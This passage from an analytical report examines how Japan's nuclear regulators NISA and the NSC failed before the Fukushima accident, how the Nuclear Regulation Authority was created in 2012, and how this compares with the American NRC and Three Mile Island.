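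After the accident, Yoshinori Moriyama, a NISA deputy director-general, complained that TEPCO should have reported the figures earlier. He was right, but NISA had known since 2006 that a wave high enough to reach the site could cut off all power, and it had not required TEPCO to act. NAIIC found that NISA neither published its evaluations of the tsunami defences nor kept records of them, so independent experts had no chance to object.

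### Thirty minutes without power

The NSC's design guidelines required a reactor to stay cool for about 30 minutes after losing both outside power and its emergency generators, an event called a station blackout. American regulators became stricter in the 1980s, after a number of power losses and generator failures. In 1988 the NRC adopted a rule requiring each plant to cope with a blackout for two to eight hours, depending on its design.

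An NSC working group compared Japanese plants with the American rule and reported in June 1993 that they already met it. Boiling-water reactors, the kind at Fukushima Daiichi, could withstand a blackout for more than eight hours, and pressurised-water reactors for more than five. The equipment was much better than the 30-minute guideline required, so the guideline alone does not explain why the plant was unprepared. A greater weakness was that the group did not discuss blackouts caused by natural disasters. TEPCO's plans relied on getting power from a neighbouring reactor, but in 2011 the tsunami disabled several reactors' generators at once, and units 1, 2 and 4 also lost their batteries.

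The working group also let the industry help write the case for leaving the guideline unchanged. Officials sent the companies a questionnaire asking them to explain why a 30-minute standard was acceptable "currently and in the future". Kansai Electric replied that it could not firmly establish the basis for the figure. TEPCO answered that the standard was acceptable as long as nobody reduced the existing safety margins, and the group's final report contained a very similar argument.

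The Investigation Committee traces the questionnaire to a section of the Science and Technology Agency that served as the NSC's secretariat. It accepts that the group may have reached its own judgement and used TEPCO's answer only for reference, but still calls the request inappropriate. NAIIC's summary treats the request as evidence of collusion but attributes it to NISA, which did not exist until 2001. The episode shows regulators outside the trade ministry depending on the industry, which counts against blaming every weak rule on NISA's place in METI.

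### Severe accidents left to the companies

Japanese regulators let companies make their own plans for severe accidents, which damage the core and go beyond what the plant was designed to handle. In 1991 a Nuclear Safety Commission panel advised companies to rely on their own expertise and the authorities not to regulate the details. The trade ministry took the same approach in 1992 because officials considered such accidents very unlikely.

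The ministry had first wanted the plans to cover fires and earthquakes as well as faults inside the plant, but the programmes the companies completed in 2002 covered only internal causes, such as mechanical failure and human error. NAIIC also found that some of the equipment for severe accidents was weaker than the ordinary safety equipment. An earthquake that broke the ordinary equipment would probably have broken that backup equipment too.

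The Investigation Committee concluded that the regulators should have considered the safety measures themselves and, if necessary, made them compulsory. It accepted that plant staff know their reactors better than officials do, which was a serious argument for voluntary measures. But it pointed out that a private company also has to make a profit and may not put safety measures in the best order.

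Shunsuke Kondo, an engineering professor who chaired several government panels on nuclear safety, told the Investigation Committee that the methods for estimating earthquake risk were already good enough to use in the early 2000s. He had intended to include earthquakes in the second round of ten-yearly plant reviews, but NISA officials remembered thinking that this was a matter for the future.

The NSC had another opportunity in October 2008, when it asked four outside experts to discuss the severe-accident plans for a new reactor at Tomari, in northern Japan. The experts recommended planning for accidents caused by large earthquakes and other outside events. According to one of them, a NISA official replied that this was a great challenge and would take a long time. The group never met again. Suzuki later explained that there were no plans for more new reactors and that the earthquake re-checks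 were keeping everyone busy. He added that a serious attempt to deal with severe accidents in Japan "would have got out of control".

NISA did begin to change its position. In April 2010 a panel of its staff and technical advisers produced an internal report on regulating severe-accident measures, including at existing reactors. In response, the power companies lobbied to slow the process. NISA planned to begin discussing the subject in public on 18 March 2011, but the earthquake struck a week before that date.

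### American precautions that did not reach the operators

In February 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing large areas of a site to explosions or fire. Section B.5.b of the order required equipment, trained staff and plans for keeping the reactor core and the stored fuel cool. The NRC kept the order's contents secret to avoid helping attackers.

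NISA officials visited the NRC in March 2006 and May 2008 to learn about its work on aircraft attacks. Akira Fukushima, who went on the second visit, recalled that the Americans allowed no notes or recordings. NISA later asked for the text of B.5.b, and the NRC refused. For several years, then, NISA had only part of the information and could not freely share it, which makes it harder to blame NISA for not passing the measures on.

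But in March 2009 the NRC published similar requirements in its ordinary safety rules. NISA spent most of the next two years studying aircraft impacts, and in January 2011 it adopted a plan to move in stages towards regulation. Its officials said they had too few staff and thought a terrorist attack was less likely in Japan than in America. The head of its emergency preparedness division said NISA had considered making better use of equipment already at a plant, but not bringing in more from outside.

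NAIIC believed the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed on the American measures and TEPCO had adopted them. Nils Diaz, a former NRC chairman, made a similar argument in October 2011. Kondo thought NISA should at least have shared the information with its own safety staff, because precautions against an attack could also help after a natural disaster. NISA seems to have treated the matter as a security issue and shared it with too few people. There is little sign that it was protecting the industry in this case.

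### The falsified inspection records

In July 2000 an engineer who had inspected TEPCO's reactors for General Electric told the trade ministry that TEPCO had concealed damage at Fukushima Daiichi unit 1. Officials asked TEPCO to investigate the allegation and gave the company the engineer's name. NISA inherited the case six months later. On 29 August 2002, more than two years after the engineer's warning, NISA announced that TEPCO had falsified inspection records. By then it suspected 29 such cases at three plants.

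The long delay and the disclosure of the engineer's name are stronger evidence that the regulator was too close to the companies than most of the technical disputes are. An agency that depends on companies for information needs people inside the industry to report what the companies leave out, and anyone who followed this case had good reason to keep quiet.

TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection. Parliament required companies to keep records of their own inspections and increased the penalties for misconduct. NISA made the ten-year safety reviews a legal requirement from October 2003.

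The scandal made NISA more careful about the honesty of records, but this last reform also made it less likely to notice dangers that honest records left out. NISA had received the companies' studies of how a core might be damaged, along with their plans for severe accidents, and evaluated both with outside experts. Under the new system, it stopped evaluating them, and inspectors mainly confirmed that the companies had followed their own review procedures. Kondo told the Investigation Committee that NISA's officials were "completely preoccupied" with restoring confidence in regulation. One official admitted that he had worried about losing the chance to examine the studies directly.

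### Staff, expertise and retirement jobs

NISA's staff belonged to METI's career system. Officials commonly changed posts after two or three years, and could move to a part of the ministry that promoted energy industries. Terasaka, for example, was a career METI official with a degree in economics. An official who expected to return to the ministry had some reason to avoid antagonizing people there, though nobody can measure how often this changed a decision. NAIIC thought the risk serious enough to recommend a strict "no-return rule" for the staff of any new regulator.

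Frequent moves also made it hard for officials to become experts. The Investigation Committee argued that a regulator must know at least as much about nuclear safety as the companies do, and found that NISA had not done enough to train specialists. The NSC had a similar problem because it relied on part-time advisers for technical work on its guidelines. NAIIC saw this lack of expertise as a cause of capture, because officials who could not judge a company's technical arguments tended to leave the decision to the company.

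Senior Japanese officials often retire into jobs in the industries their ministries oversee, a practice called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". In May 2011 METI counted 68 former officials who had become executives or advisers at 12 power companies over the previous 50 years, and 13 of them were still there. Toru Ishida, who had headed METI's energy agency, became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011, months after leaving the ministry.

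These numbers show a lasting connection between the ministry and the industry, but not that inspectors traded favours for jobs. Sixty-eight people in 50 years is about 1.4 a year, and the count covers all of METI. Ishida's job had been to promote energy supply, not to regulate reactors. The practice mattered more because NISA was part of METI, so NISA officials could be regulating a company that employed one of the ministry's former leaders.

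### Keeping the public calm

In March 2006 a working group of the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) began considering a change to emergency plans recommended by the IAEA. Under the change, people living within about 5 kilometres of a plant would evacuate as soon as there were signs of core damage, without waiting for a release of radiation. Existing plans covered a radius of 8 to 10 kilometres, but the planners assumed that the containment would not fail.

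NISA strongly opposed the idea. It argued that a large release was extremely unlikely in Japan, and that a new zone would cause confusion and make people doubt the existing plans. In May its head, Kenkichi Hirose, had lunch with members of the NSC. According to Shizuyo Kusumi, one of the commissioners, Hirose told them "Don't wake a sleeping child" and asked why they wanted to stir up anxiety again after the Tokaimura accident.

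The NSC did not consider public anxiety a rational objection, but it still left the zone out of the main text of its revised guidelines, partly because Japan did not yet have the alert levels officials would need to decide when to evacuate. According to NAIIC, the NSC itself also feared that alarm about emergency plans might spread to a programme for using plutonium fuel in ordinary reactors. This is some of the clearest evidence that promotion affected safety decisions, because regulators worried about the effect of evacuation planning on support for nuclear power even though it would not have forced any reactor to close for repairs.

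NISA also tried to influence public meetings about the plutonium programme. In July 2011 the power companies Shikoku Electric and Chubu Electric disclosed that NISA had asked them to bring supporters to public symposiums, held in 2006 and 2007 respectively, and to arrange favourable questions. Chubu said it had encouraged people to attend but had decided not to plant questions. Later that year, an outside committee appointed by METI confirmed that officials from NISA and the energy agency had made such requests for several events. The meetings were supposed to let residents question the plans, and a regulator could learn little from them if it filled the seats with supporters.

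### The 2007 review and the extension for unit 1

International reviewers were less critical of NISA before the accident than the Japanese inquiries were afterwards. The IAEA team that visited in June 2007 considered NISA effectively independent of METI's energy agency and suggested that the law could make this clearer. It also asked Japan to clarify NISA's role in relation to the NSC, especially in writing safety guides. This was sensible because the two bodies shared the work, so each could leave a difficult change to the other, as they largely did with severe accidents. But visiting experts could study the legal division of work more easily than how officials behaved when a new rule threatened an old reactor.

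Fukushima Daiichi unit 1 began commercial operation in March 1971. Japan had no fixed limit on a reactor's life at the time, but the owner of an ageing reactor had to assess its condition and get a new maintenance plan approved every ten years. On 7 February 2011 NISA approved TEPCO's plan to run unit 1 for another decade without first requiring the company to finish the earthquake re-check or reinforce the reactor.

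## How Japan rebuilt its nuclear regulator in 2012

On 15 August 2011, five months after the accident, the Japanese government decided to take nuclear regulation away from METI. The main parties agreed on this but argued until the following June about how much control ministers should have over the new regulator.

### An agency or a commission

Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda's government, led by the Democratic Party of Japan, proposed a nuclear safety agency under the environment minister. The two largest opposition parties, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and New Komeito, wanted a commission under Article 3 of the National Government Organization Act. Such a commission makes rules and grants permits in its own name, and the minister whose ministry houses it cannot direct its decisions. Japan's competition regulator works this way. The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) had been a weaker,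 advisory body under Article 8 of the same Act.

The government's plan would have ended METI's conflict of interest, because the environment minister was not responsible for the electricity supply. But the minister would still have belonged to a cabinet with an energy policy, and in June 2012 that cabinet was planning to restart two reactors at the Oi plant before the new regulator could write its safety standards. The best argument for the plan was that elected ministers answer to voters and may need to take charge in an emergency.

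On 31 January 2012 the cabinet approved its bill to create a new nuclear regulatory agency, which it hoped to open on 1 April. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired parliament's inquiry, NAIIC, objected at once that the government had settled the regulator's form while he was still investigating why the existing one had failed. Chief Cabinet Secretary Osamu Fujimura answered that the new organisation was essential (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary (Excerpt)*, 2012). The parties failed to agree in March, and Asahi Shimbun's *New nuclear watchdog not in the cards for April 1* reported that some members on both sides wanted to wait for NAIIC's findings. NISA, the existing regulator, went on supervising the plants in the meantime.

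The opposition had strong bargaining power because the government lacked a majority in the upper house. On 14 June the three parties agreed on a new bill based on the LDP and Komeito draft, and the cabinet's bill was dropped. The parties also limited the prime minister's power to give emergency orders, which could not override the commission's judgements "based on technical knowledge and expertise", according to Asahi Shimbun's *Parties leave open operating limits for nuclear reactors*. The lower house passed the bill on 15 June, and the upper house passed it on 20 June by 206 votes to 28.

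The LDP wanted an independent regulator, but not as a way to shut reactors down. In the same negotiations, it attacked the government's proposed 40-year limit on reactor operation as unreasonable. As in the United States in 1974, people who disagreed about nuclear power could support separating its regulation from its promotion.

The Communist Party thought the bill did not sufficiently separate nuclear promotion from regulation. Its upper house member Tadayoshi Ichida pointed out that the Environment Ministry itself favoured nuclear power as a way to meet Japan's climate target, the party-aligned Japan Press Weekly reported. This was a fair objection to placing the regulator under the ministry, but a weaker one against a commission that the minister could not instruct.

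### The commissioners and the Environment Ministry

The prime minister appoints the chairman and four commissioners of the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) with parliament's consent. The chairman serves a five-year term, and the law makes dismissal difficult. The first four commissioners received terms of two or three years, so their seats did not all become vacant at once. One of them, Kunihiko Shimazaki, oversaw work on earthquakes and tsunamis.

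Noda appointed the regulator's first five members on 19 September 2012 without parliament's prior consent, under an exception that applied because the nuclear emergency was still in force. Parliament consented on 15 February 2013. Some lawmakers had objected to the chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, because he had held senior posts in organisations that supported Japan's nuclear programme, according to AFP's *Japan gets new nuclear watchdog* (2012).

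The Act bars people who work for nuclear companies from serving as commissioners, but that did not exclude someone with Tanaka's background. A stricter rule would have been hard to apply in a country where most nuclear experts had worked for the industry or the government's nuclear programme. Payments from industry were also a concern. During the debate on the bill, Ichida said that the NSC's chairman, Haruki Madarame, had received several million yen from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, a reactor builder. In October 2012 the NRA took up requirements for the openness and neutrality of the outside experts who advise it.

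The NRA is administratively part of the Environment Ministry, and observers disagree about how much this matters. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Trustworthiness of Nuclear Energy Questioned* (2021) argues that the ministry's control over the budget and staff appointments makes the NRA less independent than its American and French counterparts, whose budgets go to the legislature for review. The IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) describes a looser connection, in which the NRA's chairman appoints the staff and the NRA sends its budget proposal to the finance ministry. It adds that the government had until then always approved the amount requested. Both agree that METI has no say in the NRA's budget or staffing, which was the main purpose of the reform.

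The NRA took over reactor regulation from METI, the NSC's work on guidelines, and the science ministry's responsibility for research reactors. In April 2013 it also took over radiation monitoring, controls on radioactive sources, and the checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. NISA and the NSC had each been able to leave difficult rules to the other, which the NRA could not do. However, nobody outside the NRA would now double-check its reviews. Lawmakers also deleted wording about the planned promotion of nuclear power from the reactor licensing law, so regulators no longer considered promotion when licensing reactors.

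### The staff and the no-return rule

*Japan gets a new nuclear safety body, now needs to write rules* reported that the NRA's secretariat opened with about 460 people from NISA, the NSC and other bodies. NISA and the NSC had together employed about as many on nuclear safety, and the IAEA noted in 2016 that many of the NRA's staff had worked for the previous regulator. Japan Press Weekly's *New nuclear regulation agency lined with nuclear promoters* (2012) complained that officials who had promoted nuclear power held the secretariat's top posts. Congress had made a similar compromise when it staffed the NRC with the AEC's regulators.

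Japanese lawmakers tried to change these officials' incentives with a "no-return rule", which NAIIC also recommended. The Act bars the NRA's secretariat staff from transferring to any government body that promotes nuclear power.

But until September 2017, the Act's first five years, it allowed exceptions where there were "unavoidable grounds". The Sasakawa Peace Foundation calls this a loophole, because it let officials return to the ministries that had lent them. Those officials probably would not have come without it, since few people would accept a permanent transfer to an agency that did not yet exist. The exception weakened the rule while most of the staff came from elsewhere, so the NRA's early record is weak evidence of how well a strict rule works.

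In March 2014 the NRA absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), which had been NISA's technical support body. Six months after the accident, it had emerged that JNES inspectors were using checklists almost identical to ones that the power companies had drafted at JNES's request. The merger gave the NRA its own researchers and analysts, which NISA had lacked, but many JNES employees had come from the power companies or reactor builders. The NRA does not let recruits from industry oversee their former employers.

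The NRA grew from 473 full-time staff in March 2013 to 920 by January 2016. The IAEA attributes most of the increase to the merger.

### Power over existing reactors

The most important new power the revised law gave the NRA was backfitting, which means requiring existing reactors to meet the latest standards. NISA had lacked this power. If a reactor does not meet the standards, the NRA can order the owner to modify it or stop running it, and can cancel the licence of an owner who disobeys. The law also made precautions against severe accidents compulsory for the first time.

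Parliament gave the commission ten months to write the new standards, and they took effect in July 2013. The Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, a private inquiry, describes their main requirements:

- **Natural hazards:** Plants must withstand larger earthquakes and tsunamis, and owners must also consider volcanoes, tornadoes and forest fires.
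- **Shared failures:** Plants need several different sources of power and cooling, so that one flood or fire cannot disable them all.
- **Severe accidents:** Owners must keep portable equipment, such as power-supply trucks and pumps, with connection points in different places.
- **Deliberate attacks:** Owners must build a separate facility from which staff can control the reactor if an aircraft hits the plant. The NRA allowed five years for this.

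The requirements on shared failures and portable equipment address what went wrong at Fukushima Daiichi, where one wave disabled the generators of several reactors. In 2013 the NRA also set a goal that an accident releasing more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, about a hundredth of the Fukushima release, should happen less than once in a million years of operation per reactor. The NRA does not treat this goal as a pass mark, because it does not think a single probability can express the safety of a plant that meets the standards.

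Japan's backfit rule is stricter than the American one in one respect. Before the NRC requires a safety improvement, it must show that the benefits justify the cost, unless the change is needed for adequate protection of the public. The NRA has no such test. A cost test would help stop regulators from demanding expensive changes that achieve little, but it needs a reasonable estimate of the risk, and Japanese experts often disagree about how likely a large earthquake or eruption is. Before 2011, TEPCO used such uncertainty as a reason to wait.

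The 40-year limit was more of a compromise. A reactor could run for 40 years from the day it passed its pre-service inspection. The NRA could then approve only one extension, of up to 20 years, whereas NISA had been able to approve repeated ten-year extensions. But the LDP won a clause in the same law requiring the new commission to "promptly review" the limit, and parliament rewrote the limit in 2023.

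### Independence and isolation

The NRA holds its commission meetings and nearly all meetings between its commissioners and the power companies in public. Tanaka said that people would become suspicious if the NRA talked to the companies behind closed doors, an understandable concern after NISA's lunches and questionnaires. He also said that in public the companies "couldn't say anything peculiar".

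Kazuto Suzuki, who chaired the Asia Pacific Initiative's inquiry, thinks the NRA went too far. He argues that it confused independence with isolation and gave the companies "homework", a list of requirements they complete and then treat as proof of safety. In his view this could create a new safety myth, because the regulator has to think of every danger itself and the companies have little reason to look for dangers the requirements don't cover. He would prefer the NRA to set goals and let the companies work out how to meet them.

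As an example, a TEPCO executive told the inquiry that NRA examiners had demanded chains on the emergency trucks parked on high ground, to stop an earthquake from tipping them over. He objected that nobody had tested how the chains would affect the response to a whole accident, in which workers would lose time removing them. His objection is reasonable, but one requirement is not much evidence about the whole system.

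Japan had already tried a version of Suzuki's alternative, in which the regulator sets goals and companies decide how to meet them. From 1992 it let companies design their own severe-accident measures, and the companies left out earthquakes and tsunamis. Eiji Hiraoka, NISA's deputy head at the time of the accident, told the inquiry that the companies still seemed to believe a regulator would give in if they lobbied enough. Goals would work better than they did in the 1990s if the regulator had the expertise to judge the companies' answers and the power to reject them. By 2020 the NRA clearly had that power but was still building the expertise.

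Another uncertainty is how much of the NRA's strictness comes from its legal design. *Governing nuclear safety in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (2020) finds that the NRA was tougher than sceptics had expected, but attributes much of its style to its chairman's personality. Although the law protects a chairman who wants to be strict, it cannot ensure that the next one will be.

### NAIIC's seven recommendations

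Parliament passed the Act about two weeks before NAIIC reported in July 2012, so the Act could not have been a response to the report. The two still had much in common, perhaps partly because Yasuhisa Shiozaki, an LDP member who had worked to create NAIIC, also helped negotiate the Act.

| NAIIC's recommendation | Position by 2021 |
|---|---|
| 1. A standing parliamentary committee to oversee the regulator | Not carried out; the lower house created a temporary committee instead |
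| 2. Reform of crisis management | Partly carried out; the NRA writes emergency guidelines, but municipalities still draw up local plans without it |
| 3. Government responsibility for victims' health and welfare | Outside the design of the regulator |
| 4. Closer monitoring of the power companies | Partly carried out; the industry created a body for companies to review one another, but parliament did not take on regular monitoring |
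| 5. A regulator that is independent, open, expert, unified and able to improve itself | Largely carried out, with the five-year exception to the no-return rule |
| 6. Reform of nuclear law, including backfitting | Largely carried out |
| 7. Independent commissions on unresolved problems, such as decommissioning and spent fuel | No permanent system |

NAIIC's first recommendation was a standing parliamentary committee that would question the regulator regularly, employ independent experts, and check whether the government was carrying out the other recommendations. NAIIC did not think this would threaten the NRA's independence, because the committee would examine the regulator's decisions without making them.

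The lower house set up a special committee in January 2013 and first used it that April, but the parties have to agree to renew it in each session. Its advisory board consists mainly of former NAIIC members, but the Sasakawa Peace Foundation judges that the committee is far from playing an oversight role. A member of the ruling party told the foundation that the reluctance arose because NAIIC had exposed failures under the Democratic Party's government, and if its work continued, "we could be the one to be denounced". The NRA sends parliament an annual report, but nobody there has a permanent duty to question it.

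The lack of a standing parliamentary committee to oversee the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) mattered, because an independent commission could become weak or unreasonable without anyone in parliament noticing. But such a committee would not necessarily have made the NRA more cautious. In the United States, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had pressed the Atomic Energy Commission to develop reactors faster.

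### The 2016 review

In January 2016, 19 regulators from 17 countries spent 12 days examining the NRA for the IAEA. They praised the speed of the reforms and found that the NRA was independent in practice as well as in law. An IAEA team had also considered NISA effectively independent in 2007, so the 2016 finding alone is weak evidence. But the 2016 team had better support for its finding in the NRA's open procedures and its strict handling of applications to restart reactors.

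The team was more critical of the NRA's staffing. The NRA had already concluded that it had too few qualified people, particularly for reviewing severe accidents and extreme natural events, and the team doubted it could recruit and keep enough. The NRA did not include safety culture or human and organisational factors among the skills it required, although NAIIC had blamed the accident largely on organisations. Its divisions worked in isolation, with separate groups inspecting each of the two main reactor types, and managers could not tell how many hours the staff spent on inspections. The team thought the NRA was concentrating so heavily on reactor safety that it neglected protection against radiation elsewhere.

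Inspection was the weakest part of the system, because the law did not guarantee inspectors free access to nuclear sites. They mostly checked fixed lists of items and had little freedom to concentrate on whatever seemed most dangerous. The 2007 team had raised the inspection problem too, and Japan had not acted on it. Parliament had given the NRA strong powers to approve or stop a reactor but much weaker means of finding out what happened inside one.

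Japan responded more fully this time. The review had produced 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority decided to revise the inspection system, strengthen radiation protection and train more specialists. It sent inspectors to train at the NRC in the United States. A senior official at TEPCO, which had little reason to flatter the inspectors, told the Sasakawa Peace Foundation that they had become more competent. Parliament changed the law to let inspectors enter plants freely and without notice, and the new system, modelled on the American one, began in April 2020.

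A follow-up team visited that January and found significant progress, according to the IAEA. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the team still wanted the NRA to finish its management system and supervise workers' radiation protection more closely. The visit came three months before the new inspections were in full operation. Charles Casto, a former NRC official who led its team in Japan after the accident, had said in 2019 that Japanese inspectors still behaved like auditors, checking companies' performance without adding much judgement.

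## Whether the combined roles caused harm and separation reduced it

In both countries, regulators who shared an agency or a minister with nuclear promoters were slow to act on known dangers, but this does not prove that the arrangement caused the delays. NISA was also short of experts, and the AEC was regulating a technology that nobody fully understood, so both might have made many of the same mistakes even if regulation had been separate from promotion. The Fukushima accident provides the most evidence for distinguishing between these causes, because four groups of investigators tried to explain it.

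### What the four Fukushima inquiries blamed

Japan had four inquiries partly because their founders did not trust one another. *Lessons From Fukushima* recounts that the LDP, then in opposition, feared the cabinet's Investigation Committee would blame earlier LDP governments for promoting nuclear power, and joined other parties in creating parliament's commission, NAIIC. Yoichi Funabashi, a former newspaper editor, started a private panel because he expected neither the government nor parliament to investigate properly.

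| Inquiry | Interviews | Main explanation for the poor preparation | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation Committee (cabinet) | Almost 800 | Regulators lacked staff, technical knowledge and authority over the companies | It had no legal power to compel evidence and did not discuss close ties between officials and companies |
| NAIIC (parliament) | Almost 1,200 people | Regulators and companies colluded, and the companies captured the regulators | Parties that distrusted the cabinet pushed for it |
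| Private panel | More than 300 people | People believed a severe accident could not happen, and regulators had few resources and unclear duties | TEPCO's top executives refused to take part |
| TEPCO | About 600 employees | Nobody could have anticipated so large a tsunami | Eight of the company's own employees ran it |

TEPCO had appointed outside experts to check its inquiry, but their chairman, Genki Yagawa, said they had no more authority than a private tutor. After public criticism, TEPCO gave up much of its explanation and, in late 2012 and early 2013, accepted many of the other three inquiries' findings about its negligence. All three considered the accident preventable and blamed the regulators as well as the company.

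They disagreed about why the regulators had failed, and each explanation suggests a different remedy. If NISA was protecting the industry, moving it out of METI would remove one source of pressure. If its officials could not judge the companies' technical arguments, they needed training and better-qualified colleagues, whichever ministry they worked for. The private panel also thought the duties of NISA and the NSC were so unclear that neither was fully answerable, which it called a "state of unaccountability". Merging the two would help make clear who was responsible.

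The earlier evidence supports all three explanations to some extent. NISA's objection to new evacuation zones looks like an attempt to protect the nuclear programme, while its slow work on severe accidents seems to have resulted at least partly from a shortage of staff. In 2012 Japan moved the regulator out of METI, merged the two safety bodies, began hiring more experts and made backfitting compulsory. Any improvement since then could have come from any of these changes, so it is impossible to tell from the NRA's record how much the move out of METI achieved by itself.

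### The NSC and the Onagawa plant

The NSC sat outside METI, but it let the power companies help justify its 30-minute blackout guideline and left the handling of severe accidents largely to them. During the accident it did no better than NISA. The Investigation Committee found that when Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked whether pumping seawater into unit 1 could restart the nuclear chain reaction, neither the NSC's chairman nor NISA's deputy head gave him an adequate answer.

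The NSC's failures show that putting a safety body outside the promoting ministry was not enough. They are weaker evidence about a separate regulator with real power, because the NSC could not grant or refuse a licence and relied on part-time advisers. It also had promotional concerns, as it worried that emergency planning might harm the plutonium programme.

A more direct comparison is with Onagawa, a plant on the same coast that had the same regulator. It went through the same earthquake and tsunami without a meltdown. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it on higher ground than TEPCO's plant, long before NISA existed. NISA's position in METI therefore cannot explain why only one plant melted down. The sites and the owners' decisions explain much more.

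But the comparison does not excuse NISA, which let the protection of each plant depend on its owner. A regulator is supposed to make a careless owner take the precautions that a careful one would take anyway. NAIIC, the only inquiry to look at Onagawa, called it a "lucky coincidence" that Onagawa and another coastal plant, Tokai Daini, had avoided a major accident. That seems a little unfair to Tohoku Electric, which chose the higher ground for Onagawa, though an even larger wave could have overwhelmed that plant too.

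### The appeal to Japanese culture

NAIIC's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, gave a broader explanation in his introduction to its report. He traced the failures to habits he considered deeply Japanese, including "reflexive obedience" and "reluctance to question authority". He wrote that other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same.

Daniel Aldrich, an American academic who studies disaster recovery, found this unsatisfying. In Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators*, he pointed out that officials move into the industries they regulate in many countries with large bureaucracies, not only in Japan. He thought Fukushima was above all a technical failure, and that preventing another would take both technical and institutional reform.

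The American record supports Aldrich. AEC officials showed drafts of an accident study to the industry and then told a critic that the study did not exist, which Japanese obedience cannot explain. National culture also cannot easily explain why Tohoku Electric and TEPCO built their plants at different heights, or why Japan's regulator became much stricter within a few years.

A weaker version of Kurokawa's argument is more plausible. In an organisation where people rarely contradict their seniors, a conflict of interest at the top may do more damage because fewer subordinates will object. That would make formal independence more important in Japan. Kurokawa's commission recommended rebuilding the institutions, so he did not treat culture as a reason to leave them alone.

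### Three Mile Island, four years after the split

The United States separated its regulator before it had a meltdown at a large commercial plant, so the years from 1975 to 1979 show what separation did without pressure on the regulator from such an accident.

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The instruments did not make the problem clear, and the operators reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core had melted by the time experts understood the problem and covered the core with water again. Walker and Wellock report that about 144,000 people left the area over five days. The containment held, and less than 20 of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped.

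President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny. It quoted an NRC commissioner who still thought the agency was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The commission found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not put overall safety first.

The NRC labelled a safety problem "generic" if it affected several plants, and could then finish licensing an individual plant without solving the problem. Studying a shared problem once instead of repeating the work for every application made some sense, but it meant that the problems affecting the most reactors were the least likely to delay any one reactor's license. The AEC had reasoned similarly in 1956, when it let PRDC start building and left the safety questions for later.

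*Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, compared eight investigations of the accident. Most investigators blamed a combination of faulty equipment, poor designs, and inadequate training and procedures. The NRC had known about many of these weaknesses for some time but had not considered most of them important. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the information together or passed it on.

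Not all of this looks like favouritism towards the industry. The AEC and then the NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks, the type of accident at the centre of the emergency cooling dispute. At Three Mile Island, a much smaller fault became serious because of how the operators responded. A regulator with no interest in promotion could also have concentrated on the wrong kind of accident.

Separation had changed some things by then. In 1972 the AEC had commissioned Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor, to estimate the chance of a severe accident. The NRC published the final study in October 1975. Rasmussen's team concluded that nuclear power was much less risky than fires, dam failures or aircraft crashes, which was welcome news for the industry. Critics inside and outside the agency questioned the study's summary, and the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary in January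 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident. The AEC's commissioners had treated their 1965 accident study very differently.

Walker and Wellock, the NRC's own historians, also argue that the agency's safety judgements were less likely to give way to development goals because it made the final decision on them. This probably describes its powers correctly, but the Kemeny Commission's findings suggest that the habits of staff who had spent years licensing reactors changed more slowly.

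The accident then prompted many reforms. The NRC tightened the training, testing and licensing of operators, put at least two resident inspectors at each site, and studied how small faults could become large ones. It also created an office to review operating experience from all plants. Such an office might have caught the earlier malfunctions. These changes were bigger than anything separation alone seems to have produced in the four years before the accident. The AEC might have made some of them too if the accident had happened in its time.

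In Japan, by contrast, the separation came only 18 months after the accident. The NRA began work while almost every reactor was shut and public distrust was intense. If an accident could change the NRC's behaviour without changing its independence, some of the NRA's strictness may also come from the accident, and may fade as people forget it.

### What the Nuclear Regulation Authority approved and refused

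The NRA's decisions on individual reactors are a better guide to its behaviour than its legal independence. *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026), a list kept by the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, shows that by March 2026 the owners of 25 of Japan's 33 operable reactors had applied to restart them under the 2013 standards. The NRA had approved 18, and 14 were back in commercial operation. A fifteenth, at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, followed in April, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan*.

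With that restart and the later withdrawal of two applications, the position in autumn 2026 was:

| Position | Reactors | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and restarted | 15 | Eleven belong to Kansai Electric or Kyushu Electric |
| Approved but not restarted | 3 | Tokai 2, Tomari 3, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7 |
| Still under review | 4 | Tomari 1 and 2, Higashidori 1, Shika 2 |
| Refused | 1 | Tsuruga 2 |
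| Application withdrawn | 2 | Hamaoka 3 and 4 |
| No application | 8 | Five are at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa |

JAIF's dates show that the NRA's review took 13 months for Takahama 1 and 2 but 12 years for Tomari 3. The median for the 18 approved reactors was about three and a half years. Each of the five boiling-water reactors, the general type used at Fukushima Daiichi, took at least four years. After September 2021 the NRA cleared no reactor until it gave Tomari 3 preliminary approval in April 2025, as The Star's *First nuclear reactor restarted in four years* (2025) reported.

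The NRA was not responsible for all the time that reactors stood idle. Takahama 1 returned to commercial operation more than seven years after the NRA approved it. Owners still had to finish safety work, pass inspections and get the consent of local governments, though the law does not strictly require that consent.

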